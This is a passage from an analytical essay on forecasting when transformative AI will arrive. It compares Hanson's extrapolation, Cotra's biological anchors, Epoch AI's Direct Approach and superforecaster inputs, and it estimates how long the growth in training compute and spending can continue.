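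Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the extrapolation on similar grounds. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, they agree that extrapolating from the small share of the economy that AI has automated would give a timeline of centuries. They would rather count the major abilities that AI still needs to have a very large economic effect, and compare that with the number it has gained in the past 10 or 15 years. This method works only if a few abilities matter much more than the rest, which Hanson denies.

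Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that in a typical year since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over about 2 percent of the tasks that people still did. At that rate, machines would take over half of the remaining tasks in 34 years, 90 percent in 114 and 99 percent in 228. The last part would take longest, because 2 percent of a shrinking remainder is fewer tasks each year. But Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and made it with ChatGPT's research tool, so the estimate is a placeholder.

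### The receding finish line

Researchers can also misjudge the distance because they don't yet know what the problem includes. *The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from around 2023, argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve them, and its main example is the self-driving car. Sixteen years after a successful 2007 competition, cars had driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel and still weren't ready for general use. Developers had to get a car to stay in its lane before they could discover what happens around fire engines, when pranksters put traffic cones on the bonnet, or in construction areas, where one driverless car stopped in wet concrete.

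Driverless taxis have spread to more cities since then, so the delay did not last forever. But an estimate made in 2007 would have missed it.

For example, suppose a field has covered 20 miles of an estimated 100 in ten years, leaving 40 years at the same pace. In the next ten years it goes twice as fast and covers 40 miles, but researchers learn that the road is 200 miles long. The remaining 140 miles will take 35 years at the new pace. After ten years at double the speed, the forecast of the time remaining has fallen by only five years.

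This could produce the thirty-year forecasts Hanson mentions, which stayed at thirty years while AI improved. It could also mean that an estimate like "5 percent" is too high. Hanson's rule is that people should judge a field as researchers conceived it twenty years earlier. This keeps them from changing the goal, but human level might require more than that conception included.

The essay gives chess as an example. Early researchers assumed that a machine would have to think to play well, and learned otherwise when they built good chess programs. The essay similarly attributes GPT-4's success on a school biology exam to shallow reasoning and a vast store of knowledge. It also argues that more neurons and data would not give language models long-term memory, and GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks' test fits that view. The essay also expresses doubt that models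 could soon handle long tasks that involve going back and revising. That looks too pessimistic, since reasoning models do a good deal of this.

The perceived distance can also shrink. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), the programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would take another decade to work properly. Two months later, after trying some new coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. A judgement that can change this much in two months is a poor basis for a forecast in either direction.

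### Would slower hardware have meant slower progress?

Both sides assume that progress depends heavily on compute. In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and improvement in algorithms.

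Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if computing costs had fallen half as much, and least if researchers' effort or algorithmic progress had been halved. This mildly supports the shared assumption. But individual answers varied widely, and the differences between inputs were small enough that Grace and colleagues read the result as evidence against cheap computing being the dominant cause. More people than expected answered 0 or 100 percent, which made the researchers suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

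The question is easy to misread. If the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, it falls about 20-fold in a decade. Half of that could mean a tenfold fall, or half as many doublings of computing per dollar, which would cut the price about 4.5-fold. If each tenfold fall in price contributes equally to progress, the first reading removes 23 percent of cheaper computing's contribution over the decade and the second removes 50 percent. Someone who took the first reading would give a much lower answer than someone who took the second, even if they agreed about how AI progress works.

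Hanson's theory has a further difficulty. If better hardware lets researchers find better algorithms, then halving the fall in computing costs should also have prevented much of the algorithmic progress. Respondents attributed a large effect to computing costs, which is consistent with this, but the survey had no question about whether they had counted the effect on algorithms.

### What happened in the subfields Hanson asked about

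Compute has grown enough since 2012 to test the two views. Amodei and Hernandez measured about a 300,000-fold increase in the compute used for the largest training runs up to 2018. GPT-3 later used roughly as much compute as the largest run in their data, and Grok 4 used about 1,700 times as much as GPT-3. Together, these increases amount to a factor of about 500 million, or 8.7 orders of magnitude in 13 years. At the thousandfold per 20 years assumed for the survey, that much growth would have taken 58 years.

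The table extends the answers for four subfields in two ways. The third column assumes equal progress every year. The fourth assumes that each answer describes the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute, and that every later thousandfold increase has the same effect. A thousandfold is an upper limit for the answers from 2016 and 2017, because part of the growth had already happened.

| Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Human level, at equal progress per year | Covered by 2025, at equal progress per order of magnitude |
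|---|---|---|---|
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 2093 | 78% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 2196 | 39% |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 2392 | 20% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | After 3990 | Under 4% |
| Explanation (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | After 5990 | Under 2% |

Language is the clearest case. At the 2012 conference where he made his first guess, Hanson was most impressed by a system that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges found 26.7 percent of its sentences true and 7.9 percent to describe a salient event. Thirteen years later, GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on Hendrycks' test, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard. Progress therefore can't have been equal each year. It could still have been equal per order of magnitude, because Cardie's answer would put the field 78 percent of the way to human level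 by now, and full marks on one test may overstate how close a model is. Kautz's answer would give 39 percent at most, which is hard to reconcile with what models can do.

For analogical reasoning, the nearest ability on the test is on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 7. Equal progress per order of magnitude predicts about 20 percent, so this result supports Xu and Shulman, though the two abilities match only approximately. One reader of Hanson's post estimated that two neural-network techniques, including arithmetic on the meanings of words, had advanced the subfield by less than 15 percent.

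Robotic grasping has no score because the test leaves out physical skills. Companies have demonstrated robots folding laundry, but a demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers expected robots to be able to fold laundry within ten years and install the wiring in a new house in 17. Grasping has not made a jump like the one in language. Both Hanson and Xu and Shulman would expect this, the latter because the field is still near the beginning, so grasping can't yet show which view is right. Robots also received little of the extra compute, most of which went into language models.

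Whether explanation is an example of acceleration depends on what Husfeldt meant by it. If the task is to explain a subject so that people understand it, language models have come much further than 2 percent, which supports acceleration. If a system has to explain how it reached its own answer, it is hard to say whether the field has made much progress, because a fluent explanation may not describe what the model actually computed.

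Hanson's typical answer of 5 percent can also be compared with GPT-5's total score of 57 percent. If every thousandfold increase in compute brings equal progress, the predicted score after 8.7 orders of magnitude is about 20 percent. If each increase brings 1.5 times as much progress as the one before, the prediction is 39 percent, and if it brings twice as much, 70 percent. GPT-5's score is between the last two. The comparison is rough, because the test counts from zero instead of from the 1992 level, and its ten abilities are not the fields Hanson asked about. But the gap between 20 and 57 percent is large, and it counts against equal progress on cognitive tasks.

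Compute alone may not explain the acceleration. The same large language models brought the improvements in language, analogies and explanation. *AGI Timelines* suggested in 2016 that a few successful approaches might make the typical subfield obsolete, and noted that neural networks were already overtaking genetic algorithms, an older method modelled on natural selection. If one general method replaced many specialised ones, progress would appear to accelerate in every subfield it reached. This would also count against Hanson's view that intelligence consists of many small tools, at least for work done with words.

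## What do direct estimates of the compute requirement imply?

The requirements discussed so far are based on researchers' impressions of progress, so they are only as reliable as those impressions. Direct estimates are based on evidence about brains or existing AI models instead. Many were made to adjust or dispute Cotra's 2020 estimate. She estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms if researchers had two to five years to design it.

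Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra considered six ways to estimate how much compute went into "training" the human brain, because there is no single obvious way to do it. The evolution anchor gives the highest estimate. The other five start from how much computation a brain does per second.

### How much a brain computes

That rate comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, who consulted more than 30 experts. He thinks 10^15 FLOP a second is more likely than not enough to do everything a human brain can do, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 at under 10 percent. His main range is 10^13 to 10^17, which he gets as follows:

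1. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second.
3. A simple model of what one signal does to the next neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Allowing up to 100 for complications gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

He thinks the same range also covers the compute needed to determine when neurons fire. It probably covers learning too, though he is less sure.

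As a check, Carlsmith also scales up from a program that does part of the brain's work. People can recognise about ten images a second, so an image classifier that uses 10^9 FLOP per image needs 10^10 FLOP a second to keep up. If a fully human-level classifier would need 100 times more, and this work takes up 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain's capacity, the whole brain comes to 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP a second. The agreement is only weak support, because he calls his guesses for the last two inputs "very made-up".

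All these figures are for running a finished system. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could already do 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second in 2020. The large compute requirements come from training, because developers have to run a model an enormous number of times to train it.

### From the brain to a training run

Cotra's simplest estimate counts the computation in one person's upbringing. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP a second, that comes to 10^24 FLOP.

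She doesn't think a developer could match a human upbringing that efficiently, because AI models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful knowledge from evolution. She therefore raises the median to 10^27 FLOP. She then lowers the probability of amounts that companies could already afford in 2020, since one of them would probably have trained such a model if that much compute were enough. This raises the median to 10^28.

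Three more of her estimates assume a neural network somewhat larger than a brain, with this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × n

- F is the FLOP the model does for each second of experience. Cotra uses 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain.
- H is the horizon length, which is roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback. For predicting the next word, this is about a second or less. For learning a profession, it could be years.
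- n is the number of training examples, each of length H. It depends on the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. She expects about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

With a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, her median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Working backwards, that implies about 10^14 examples.

The genome anchor uses the same computing rate but assumes only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, one for each byte of information in the human genome. Cotra objected that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same logic a mouse-sized model that quickly learns new games should have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Researchers had tried and failed to build systems that learn this way.

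The table gives her medians and the probability she assigned to each anchor.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One person's first 32 years, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Typical example lasts 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Typical example lasts 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
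| Long horizon | Typical example lasts a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | No estimate | 10% |

The weights, added from the top row down, reach 50% in the medium-horizon row. That suggests an overall median of roughly 3 × 10^34 FLOP, though the anchors' ranges overlap a lot. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

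Horizon length is Cotra's biggest uncertainty, and it accounts for the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon estimates. A task's duration doesn't determine its horizon length. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play it well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast reactions made up for mediocre strategy.

If training requires a mixture of horizons, the average horizon depends on how much of the data can go to short ones. In one simple model, a fixed share of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of the remainder to those with the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is then 15 minutes if the share is 80 percent and 4.4 years if it is 20 percent.

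The training compute requirement rises more than proportionally with the brain estimate, because a model that does more computation usually has more parameters and so needs more examples. Cotra says that multiplying F by ten multiplies training compute by about 100. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore implies a range of about eight orders of magnitude in the training compute required for a brain-sized network.

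### From the requirement to 2050

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the growth Cotra assumed. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would double every two years until 2040, then grow more slowly up to a limit of 1 percent of GDP. The price of compute would halve every 2.5 years.

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total improvement by 2100 at about 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors and up to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

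With these inputs, the model gave an 8 percent chance that developers would have enough compute by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050, though she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". In 2022 she moved the median to 2040.

### Text that a judge can't tell from a person's

Epoch AI's Direct Approach does without the brain. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that researchers fitted to the results of many training runs. The formula predicts how well a language model will do from its size and the amount of text in its training:

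L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in real text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A and B are constants of about 306 and 411. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will say. The other two terms measure how much worse the model is than a perfect one, and they shrink as N and D grow.

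This shortfall also limits how well anyone can tell the model's writing from a person's. With a smaller shortfall, each token gives a judge less evidence, so the judge has to read more. If a judge would need to read more than a whole scientific paper to notice a difference, the model can presumably write papers as good as a scientist's.

Epoch AI estimates that a human judge should need to read between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, compared with about 5,600 for a typical paper, and that human judges need about 53 times as many tokens as a perfect judge. The requirement can be calculated from the central inputs in three steps, using a simplified version of the method. The 9 to 1 odds in step 2 are an added assumption.

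1. The midpoint of the range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 21,000 tokens for a human judge. Dividing by 53 gives about 400 for a perfect one.
2. For a perfect judge to reach odds of 9 to 1 after 400 tokens, the shortfall has to be ln(9) / 400, or about 0.0055 per token.
3. The cheapest model with that shortfall has about 10^15 parameters and 2 × 10^18 training tokens. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training it takes about 10^34 FLOP.

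Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound because imitating people is only one way to automate their reasoning, and developers may find another that needs less compute. For example, a model that wrote correct proofs in a strange style would fail the judge's test but still do useful mathematics. Epoch AI thinks the bound is probably at most a few orders of magnitude too high if today's kind of model remains dominant. For its central estimate, it multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between 10^25 FLOP and the bound by five sevenths, which lowers the requirement from 10^34 FLOP to about 3 × 10^31.

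The bound is less secure than the formula suggests. Researchers fitted the scaling law to internet text, not scientific papers, and it has to hold for nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs of 2023. The requirement also depends heavily on how skilled the judge is. Halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by about 90. In Epoch AI's internal poll, estimates of a human judge's handicap ranged from 10 at the 15th percentile to 290 at the 85th, and that range alone changes the unadjusted requirement by nearly ten orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach replaces a guess about what the brain does with an equally rough guess about how good people are at spotting AI text.

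With the adjusted requirement, Epoch AI's forecasting model gave a median of 2029 for transformative AI. The chance by 2030 was 57 percent, compared with 8 percent in Cotra's model. The 90th percentile was 2084, which leaves a 10 percent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by then.

### How far away the requirements are

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms in his 2023 model, for AI that can readily do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumes that AI able to do a fifth of those tasks, measured by economic value, would need 10,000 times less, or 10^32 FLOP. His main addition to Cotra's approach is that such AI would speed up research on hardware and algorithms before full human-level AI arrives.

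The next table shows how long it would take to reach each requirement from Grok 4, the largest training run with a public estimate. The last two columns are calculations, not published forecasts, and both count from Grok 4's release in mid-2025. The first assumes that training compute grows 5x a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The second adds algorithmic progress of 3x a year, including progress between the base year and 2025. Five years of progress at that rate is a 243-fold gain, so Grok 4's training compute is equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

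| Estimate | FLOP | Algorithms from | Years, compute growth only | Years, with algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, unadjusted | 10^24 | Not applicable | Passed | Passed |
| Lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 2020 | 1.9 | Passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2020 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
| Direct Approach, central | 3 × 10^31 | 2023 | 6.8 | 3.3 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 2020 | 9.7 | 3.7 |
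| Direct Approach, upper bound | 10^34 | 2023 | 10.4 | 5.4 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2020 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Davidson | 10^36 | 2020 | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2020 | 16.2 | 7.6 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2020 | 20.5 | 10.1 |

Even the evolution anchor would take only about ten years to reach if both trends continued, although it is doubtful that spending could keep up for that long. Algorithmic progress has a large effect on the older estimates because it closes part of the gap before 2025 and speeds up growth afterwards. Epoch AI's range is 2x to 6x a year, and the medium-horizon wait would be 6.3 years at 2x or 2.6 years at 6x, instead of 4.6.

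Developers passed the 10^24 FLOP mark years ago, and GPT-4's training used about 20 times that amount. The adjusted lifetime anchor is a fairer test, and Grok 4's training appears to have passed that too, even if algorithms improved only 2x a year. Yet AI hasn't raised economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent, the jump Cotra had in mind.

This result changes the forecast very little. The lifetime anchor had a weight of only 5 percent, and half of its probability was above its median, so the result rules out about 2.5 percent of the total probability. It does count against the common shortcut of comparing a computer with one brain or one upbringing and expecting human-level AI when the numbers match. The short-horizon anchor will be a better test because it has a weight of 20 percent. If both trends have continued, the largest run will reach that anchor's median in early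 2027.

### What Cotra's forecast got wrong

The blogger Scott Alexander looks back at the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right about most of the difficult things, especially that AI would keep improving through more compute, but that a median in the 2050s is no longer plausible. He relies for the explanation on John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had forecast that effective compute would grow about 3.6x a year, while the data showed 10.7x.

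Faster algorithmic progress accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. Cotra expected algorithms to improve about 1.3x a year, compared with 3x in the data. Longer training runs, which she had left out, explain some of the rest.

The projected date depends heavily on the growth rate. GPT-3's compute is 11 orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon requirement. Growth of 3.6x a year would close that gap in about 20 years, by 2040, and growth of 10.7x a year would close it in under 11, by early 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2040 because she also expected growth to slow down. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the model's estimate moved from 2043 to 2030.

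Alexander takes this as good news for forecasting, since correcting a single input would have brought the forecast close to what people expect now. But what people expect now is also a forecast, and if human-level AI doesn't arrive by around 2030, the corrected forecast will have been too early.

The choice of horizon makes a large difference in the table above. Even with fast algorithmic progress, the wait is under two years for the short horizon and six years longer for the long one. This contradicts his view that the choice hardly matters because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

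Alexander considers the short horizon ruled out because METR, an organisation that tests AI models, finds that they can already do tasks that take people hours, and they still aren't AGI. That mixes up two meanings of "horizon". METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person, while Cotra's H refers to the length of the training examples. Developers train language models mostly by next-word prediction, which has a very short horizon in Cotra's sense. If those models then learn day-long tasks with relatively little extra training, that supports the low estimates.

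A published reply to Alexander objects to averaging the anchors. Averaging reduces error when the numbers are measurements of the same thing, but the anchors are different guesses about how AI will develop, and averaging them doesn't help if none of them is right. The reply also disputes Alexander's claim that no new paradigm has appeared. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. Reasoning models made up the difference by doing more computation while answering, which Cotra's formula doesn't count.

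Alexander acknowledges the change but considers it too small to explain the miss. They mostly disagree about how large a change has to be before it counts as a new paradigm. Either way, developers found a source of progress that training compute doesn't measure, so the requirement may be lower than any estimate based on training alone.

### Other forecasters did worse

Cotra's miss looks better next to other forecasts from the time. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which included questions similar to three of the inputs to Cotra's model. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, and Hadshar put their median answers into the model.

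| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Enough compute by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
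| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The 40-year gap comes mostly from spending, which the superforecasters clearly underestimated. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run in 2023 cost about $61 million, well above the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Multiplying their first two inputs gives 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest run of 2024, half of what Gemini Ultra used in 2023.

Cotra's inputs give a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for 2025, roughly eight times Grok 4's compute. So she overestimated the size of training runs in 2025, even though she underestimated the overall growth of effective compute.

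The comparison isn't entirely fair to the superforecasters. The price question asked about retail prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get, and the algorithm question covered only image recognition. The superforecasters also didn't accept Cotra's model. With their inputs, it gives a 35 percent chance of enough compute for transformative AI by 2070, but when Hadshar's colleagues asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75 percent. The definition of transformative AI required the world economy to grow by more than 15 percent in a year. They gave only a 3 percent chance of growth that fast by 2100, which is inconsistent because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

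### Why the rate of algorithmic progress is so uncertain

Algorithmic progress was the input that contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast, and the one she had studied least. Alexander quotes her as saying she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet measurement, which covered only six models and implies progress of about 1.7x a year.

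She then chose slower rates because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet test progress towards a transformative model. That adjustment explains only about 30 percent of her error, since the unadjusted rate of 1.7x was already far below the 3x that Epoch AI later estimated.

One reason is that the rate depends on the task. Alexander says later research found tenfold differences between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard ones. It is unclear which kind human-level AI resembles. The measurements are rough even for one field. Epoch AI cites an estimate for computer vision of 2.5x a year, with an 80 percent interval from about 1.8x to 6x. Over five years, the ends of that interval compound to gains of about 17x and 7,500x.

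Estimates of algorithmic progress can also be statistically biased, because researchers usually make them by comparing models that differ in both compute and methods. If the companies with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the analysis attributes some of the algorithms' effect to compute and underestimates progress. If developers with little compute have the best algorithms, it overestimates progress. In simulations, this bias can make the estimate up to four times too high or too low. There is weak evidence that Epoch AI's estimate for language models is too high, perhaps by a factor of nine.

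The base year is also a problem. Part of Cotra's estimate rests on her comparisons of designed and evolved systems, such as dialysis machines and kidneys. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays David Schneider-Joseph's point that these comparisons have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

If so, it isn't clear that a requirement "with 2020 algorithms" should fall by 3x for every year since 2020. If someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and labelled the result "2000 algorithms", the extra 20 years of progress at that rate would make today's requirement 3.5 billion times lower. The objection is weaker for the amount of training data, which Cotra did estimate from the models of her time.

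Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra should have used ranges rather than single values for algorithmic progress and price trends. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely, and a wide range for algorithmic progress would have raised that probability.

### Does biology say anything about engineered minds?

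Yudkowsky thinks the whole approach is mistaken. In the passages that Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes, he argues that brains and AI systems use computation in such different ways that we can learn almost nothing about one from the amount the other uses. He also says the first AGI might not have the properties that Cotra estimates, for example because an important part of it isn't a neural network.

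Yudkowsky compares her forecast with one by Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI for 2010 to 2020, when he expected computers to match the brain. Yudkowsky says that even if Moravec was right about the brain, he could not have known what that much computing power would produce. Yudkowsky is also suspicious that her median is exactly 30 years away, as so many earlier forecasts were.

Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, replies that the estimates don't have to describe how anyone will actually build AGI. Suppose one very wasteful method would work with 10^34 FLOP. By the time developers can afford that much compute, somebody will have used either that method or a more efficient one. The forecast then gives a rough latest date for AGI, and a new paradigm would only make it arrive sooner. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he agrees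 with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful.

The reply depends on whether the wasteful method would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't. Before GPT-4 came out, he expected that a GPT model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined GPT-4 would reach. Models have since improved much more than that, but developers changed how they train them, so nobody has run the experiment he described. The success of reasoning models partly supports his view that new methods matter. Karnofsky agrees that the exact GPT design might fail but thinks something fairly close to it would be enough.

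Reading the estimates as a bound also makes them harder to test. If AGI arrives in 2030, a latest date of 2050 will have been correct but of little help to anyone planning for the 2030s. Cotra instead used her result as a rough central estimate. Her model could be too optimistic in the short run, because developers also need data and testing, and too pessimistic in the long run, because somebody may have found a different method by then.

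Yudkowsky's date looks closer so far. According to *Biological Anchors*, he had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired Cotra's model, recalls putting his own estimates into it soon after the report came out and also getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a model that can give either 2030 or 2050 mostly reflects what its user already believed. Kokotajlo says that trying different inputs instead changed his intuitions.

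## How long can the recent growth in compute continue?

The waiting times in the last section assume that training compute keeps growing 5x a year for as long as necessary, which for the evolution anchor means 20 years. Nobody could pay for that, because a dollar buys about 1.49x as much AI computing each year as it did the year before. Rising spending has to supply the rest of the growth, and spending on one project can't grow faster than the world economy for long.

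### The budget limit

The date when the money runs out comes from the same kind of formula as before:

years left = log(largest affordable cost / cost today) / log(yearly growth in cost)

The table starts with Grok 4's training cost of $500 million in mid-2025 and multiplies it by 3.5 each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), $1 trillion is almost 1 percent of world output, so the table takes world output to be $110 trillion a year.

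| Cost of one training run | Years from mid-2025 | Reached in | Compute at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 4.8 | 2030 | 10^30 FLOP |
| $1.1 trillion (1% of world output) | 6.1 | 2031 | 10^31 FLOP |
| $11 trillion (10%) | 8.0 | 2033 | 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| $110 trillion (all of it) | 9.8 | 2035 | 4 × 10^33 FLOP |

A single training run would cost 1 percent of world output after about six years and all of it after about ten. Spending all of it is impossible, and even 1 percent is hard to imagine, because the entire AI industry is spending roughly that much on chips and data centres in 2026.

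Changing the inputs moves these dates little. Allowing for world economic growth of 3.5 percent a year delays them by two or three months. A starting cost four times as high would make every date about a year earlier. If costs grew only 2.5x a year, the cost of a run would reach 1 percent of world output in 2033 and all of it in 2038.

The $500 million covers the use of the chips during the run, but the developer or its suppliers must first buy the whole cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and cost about $35 billion. One percent of world output is only about 30 times that up-front cost.

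Once spending stops outgrowing the economy, compute can grow only as fast as prices fall and the economy expands, or about 1.5x a year at current rates.

### Earlier forecasts of the limit

In OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Amodei and Hernandez first measured the fast growth, reporting 10x a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled about every two years. OpenAI already expected cost to stop the fast growth eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon. The largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI concluded that "absolute limits remain far away". Growth of 10x a year would close that gap in five or six years.

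Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out the limit two months later:

1. Compute was growing tenfold a year while its price fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. The largest experiment so far, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, had cost about $10 million.
3. A private company could spend at most about $20 billion, the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Costs would get there in about 3.5 to 4.5 years.
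4. The US government could spend about $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, as it had on the Manhattan Project. That would take 5 to 6 years.
5. Specialised chips that made computing another 1,000 times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years.

He therefore estimated that the growth in compute could last another 3.5 to 10 years, ending between 2022 and 2028. For it to last much beyond a decade, he wrote, the economy would have to grow tenfold or more each year.

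Carey presented these as upper bounds, and the trend stopped long before it reached any of them. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2017 by OpenAI's count, and GPT-3 took only about twice as much in 2020. At 10x a year, the largest training run of March 2023 would have used about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 2,000 times what GPT-4 used. Carey also quotes Greg Brockman of OpenAI telling a congressional committee that the company expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. That would have meant a 100,000-fold increase, but the actual increase from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 was about 125-fold.

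*On AI and Compute*, a 2019 follow-up, estimated that companies could sustain the growth for at most about two and a half more years. It suggested that they might hold research budgets steady, so that money for AI would have to come out of other research. It also said that nobody had good data on whether the trend had continued since 2017. The trend had probably already ended by 2019.

The surge of the 2010s was largely a one-time catch-up. OpenAI found that from 2012 to 2014 most researchers trained on one to eight chips, because they lacked the software and equipment to use more. By 2016 they were using 10 to 100, and then new methods for splitting up the work, along with Google's own AI chips, raised the limit again. A field can go from a few chips to thousands very quickly when the chips are already on sale and the total cost is small, but each increase after that costs much more.

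In a 2022 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser concluded that the growth "cannot be sustained for long" and might already be slowing. They gave three reasons: training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. They thought developers would almost certainly be unable to overcome all three well enough to maintain the previous decade's pace.

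That was too pessimistic, at least about the timing. They put the increase in compute between a 2012 model and a 2020 one at 600,000-fold, or about 5.3x a year. Compute then grew about 4.3x a year from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and Epoch AI's trend for the largest language models since 2020 is 5x a year, so growth slowed slightly or not at all. All three obstacles were real, but companies found they could sell what the models produced, and the revenue paid for more chips than any research budget would have.

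Epoch AI repeated Carey's calculation in 2022 with its own data, in which compute doubled every six months, or grew 4x a year. It considered three scenarios.

| Scenario | Time for a tenfold price fall | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth ends around | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow hardware progress | 12 years | Very few | 2030 | 75% |
| Moderate | 7 years | 3 | 2034 | 20% |
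| Fast | 4 years | 6 | 2040 | 5% |

Those dates are still in the future, but the same exercise gave yearly projections that can already be checked. The median projection for 2025 was about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 used about six times the median and more than three times the top of the range. In the simulations, growth began to taper in 2022, but actual growth hasn't tapered much so far.

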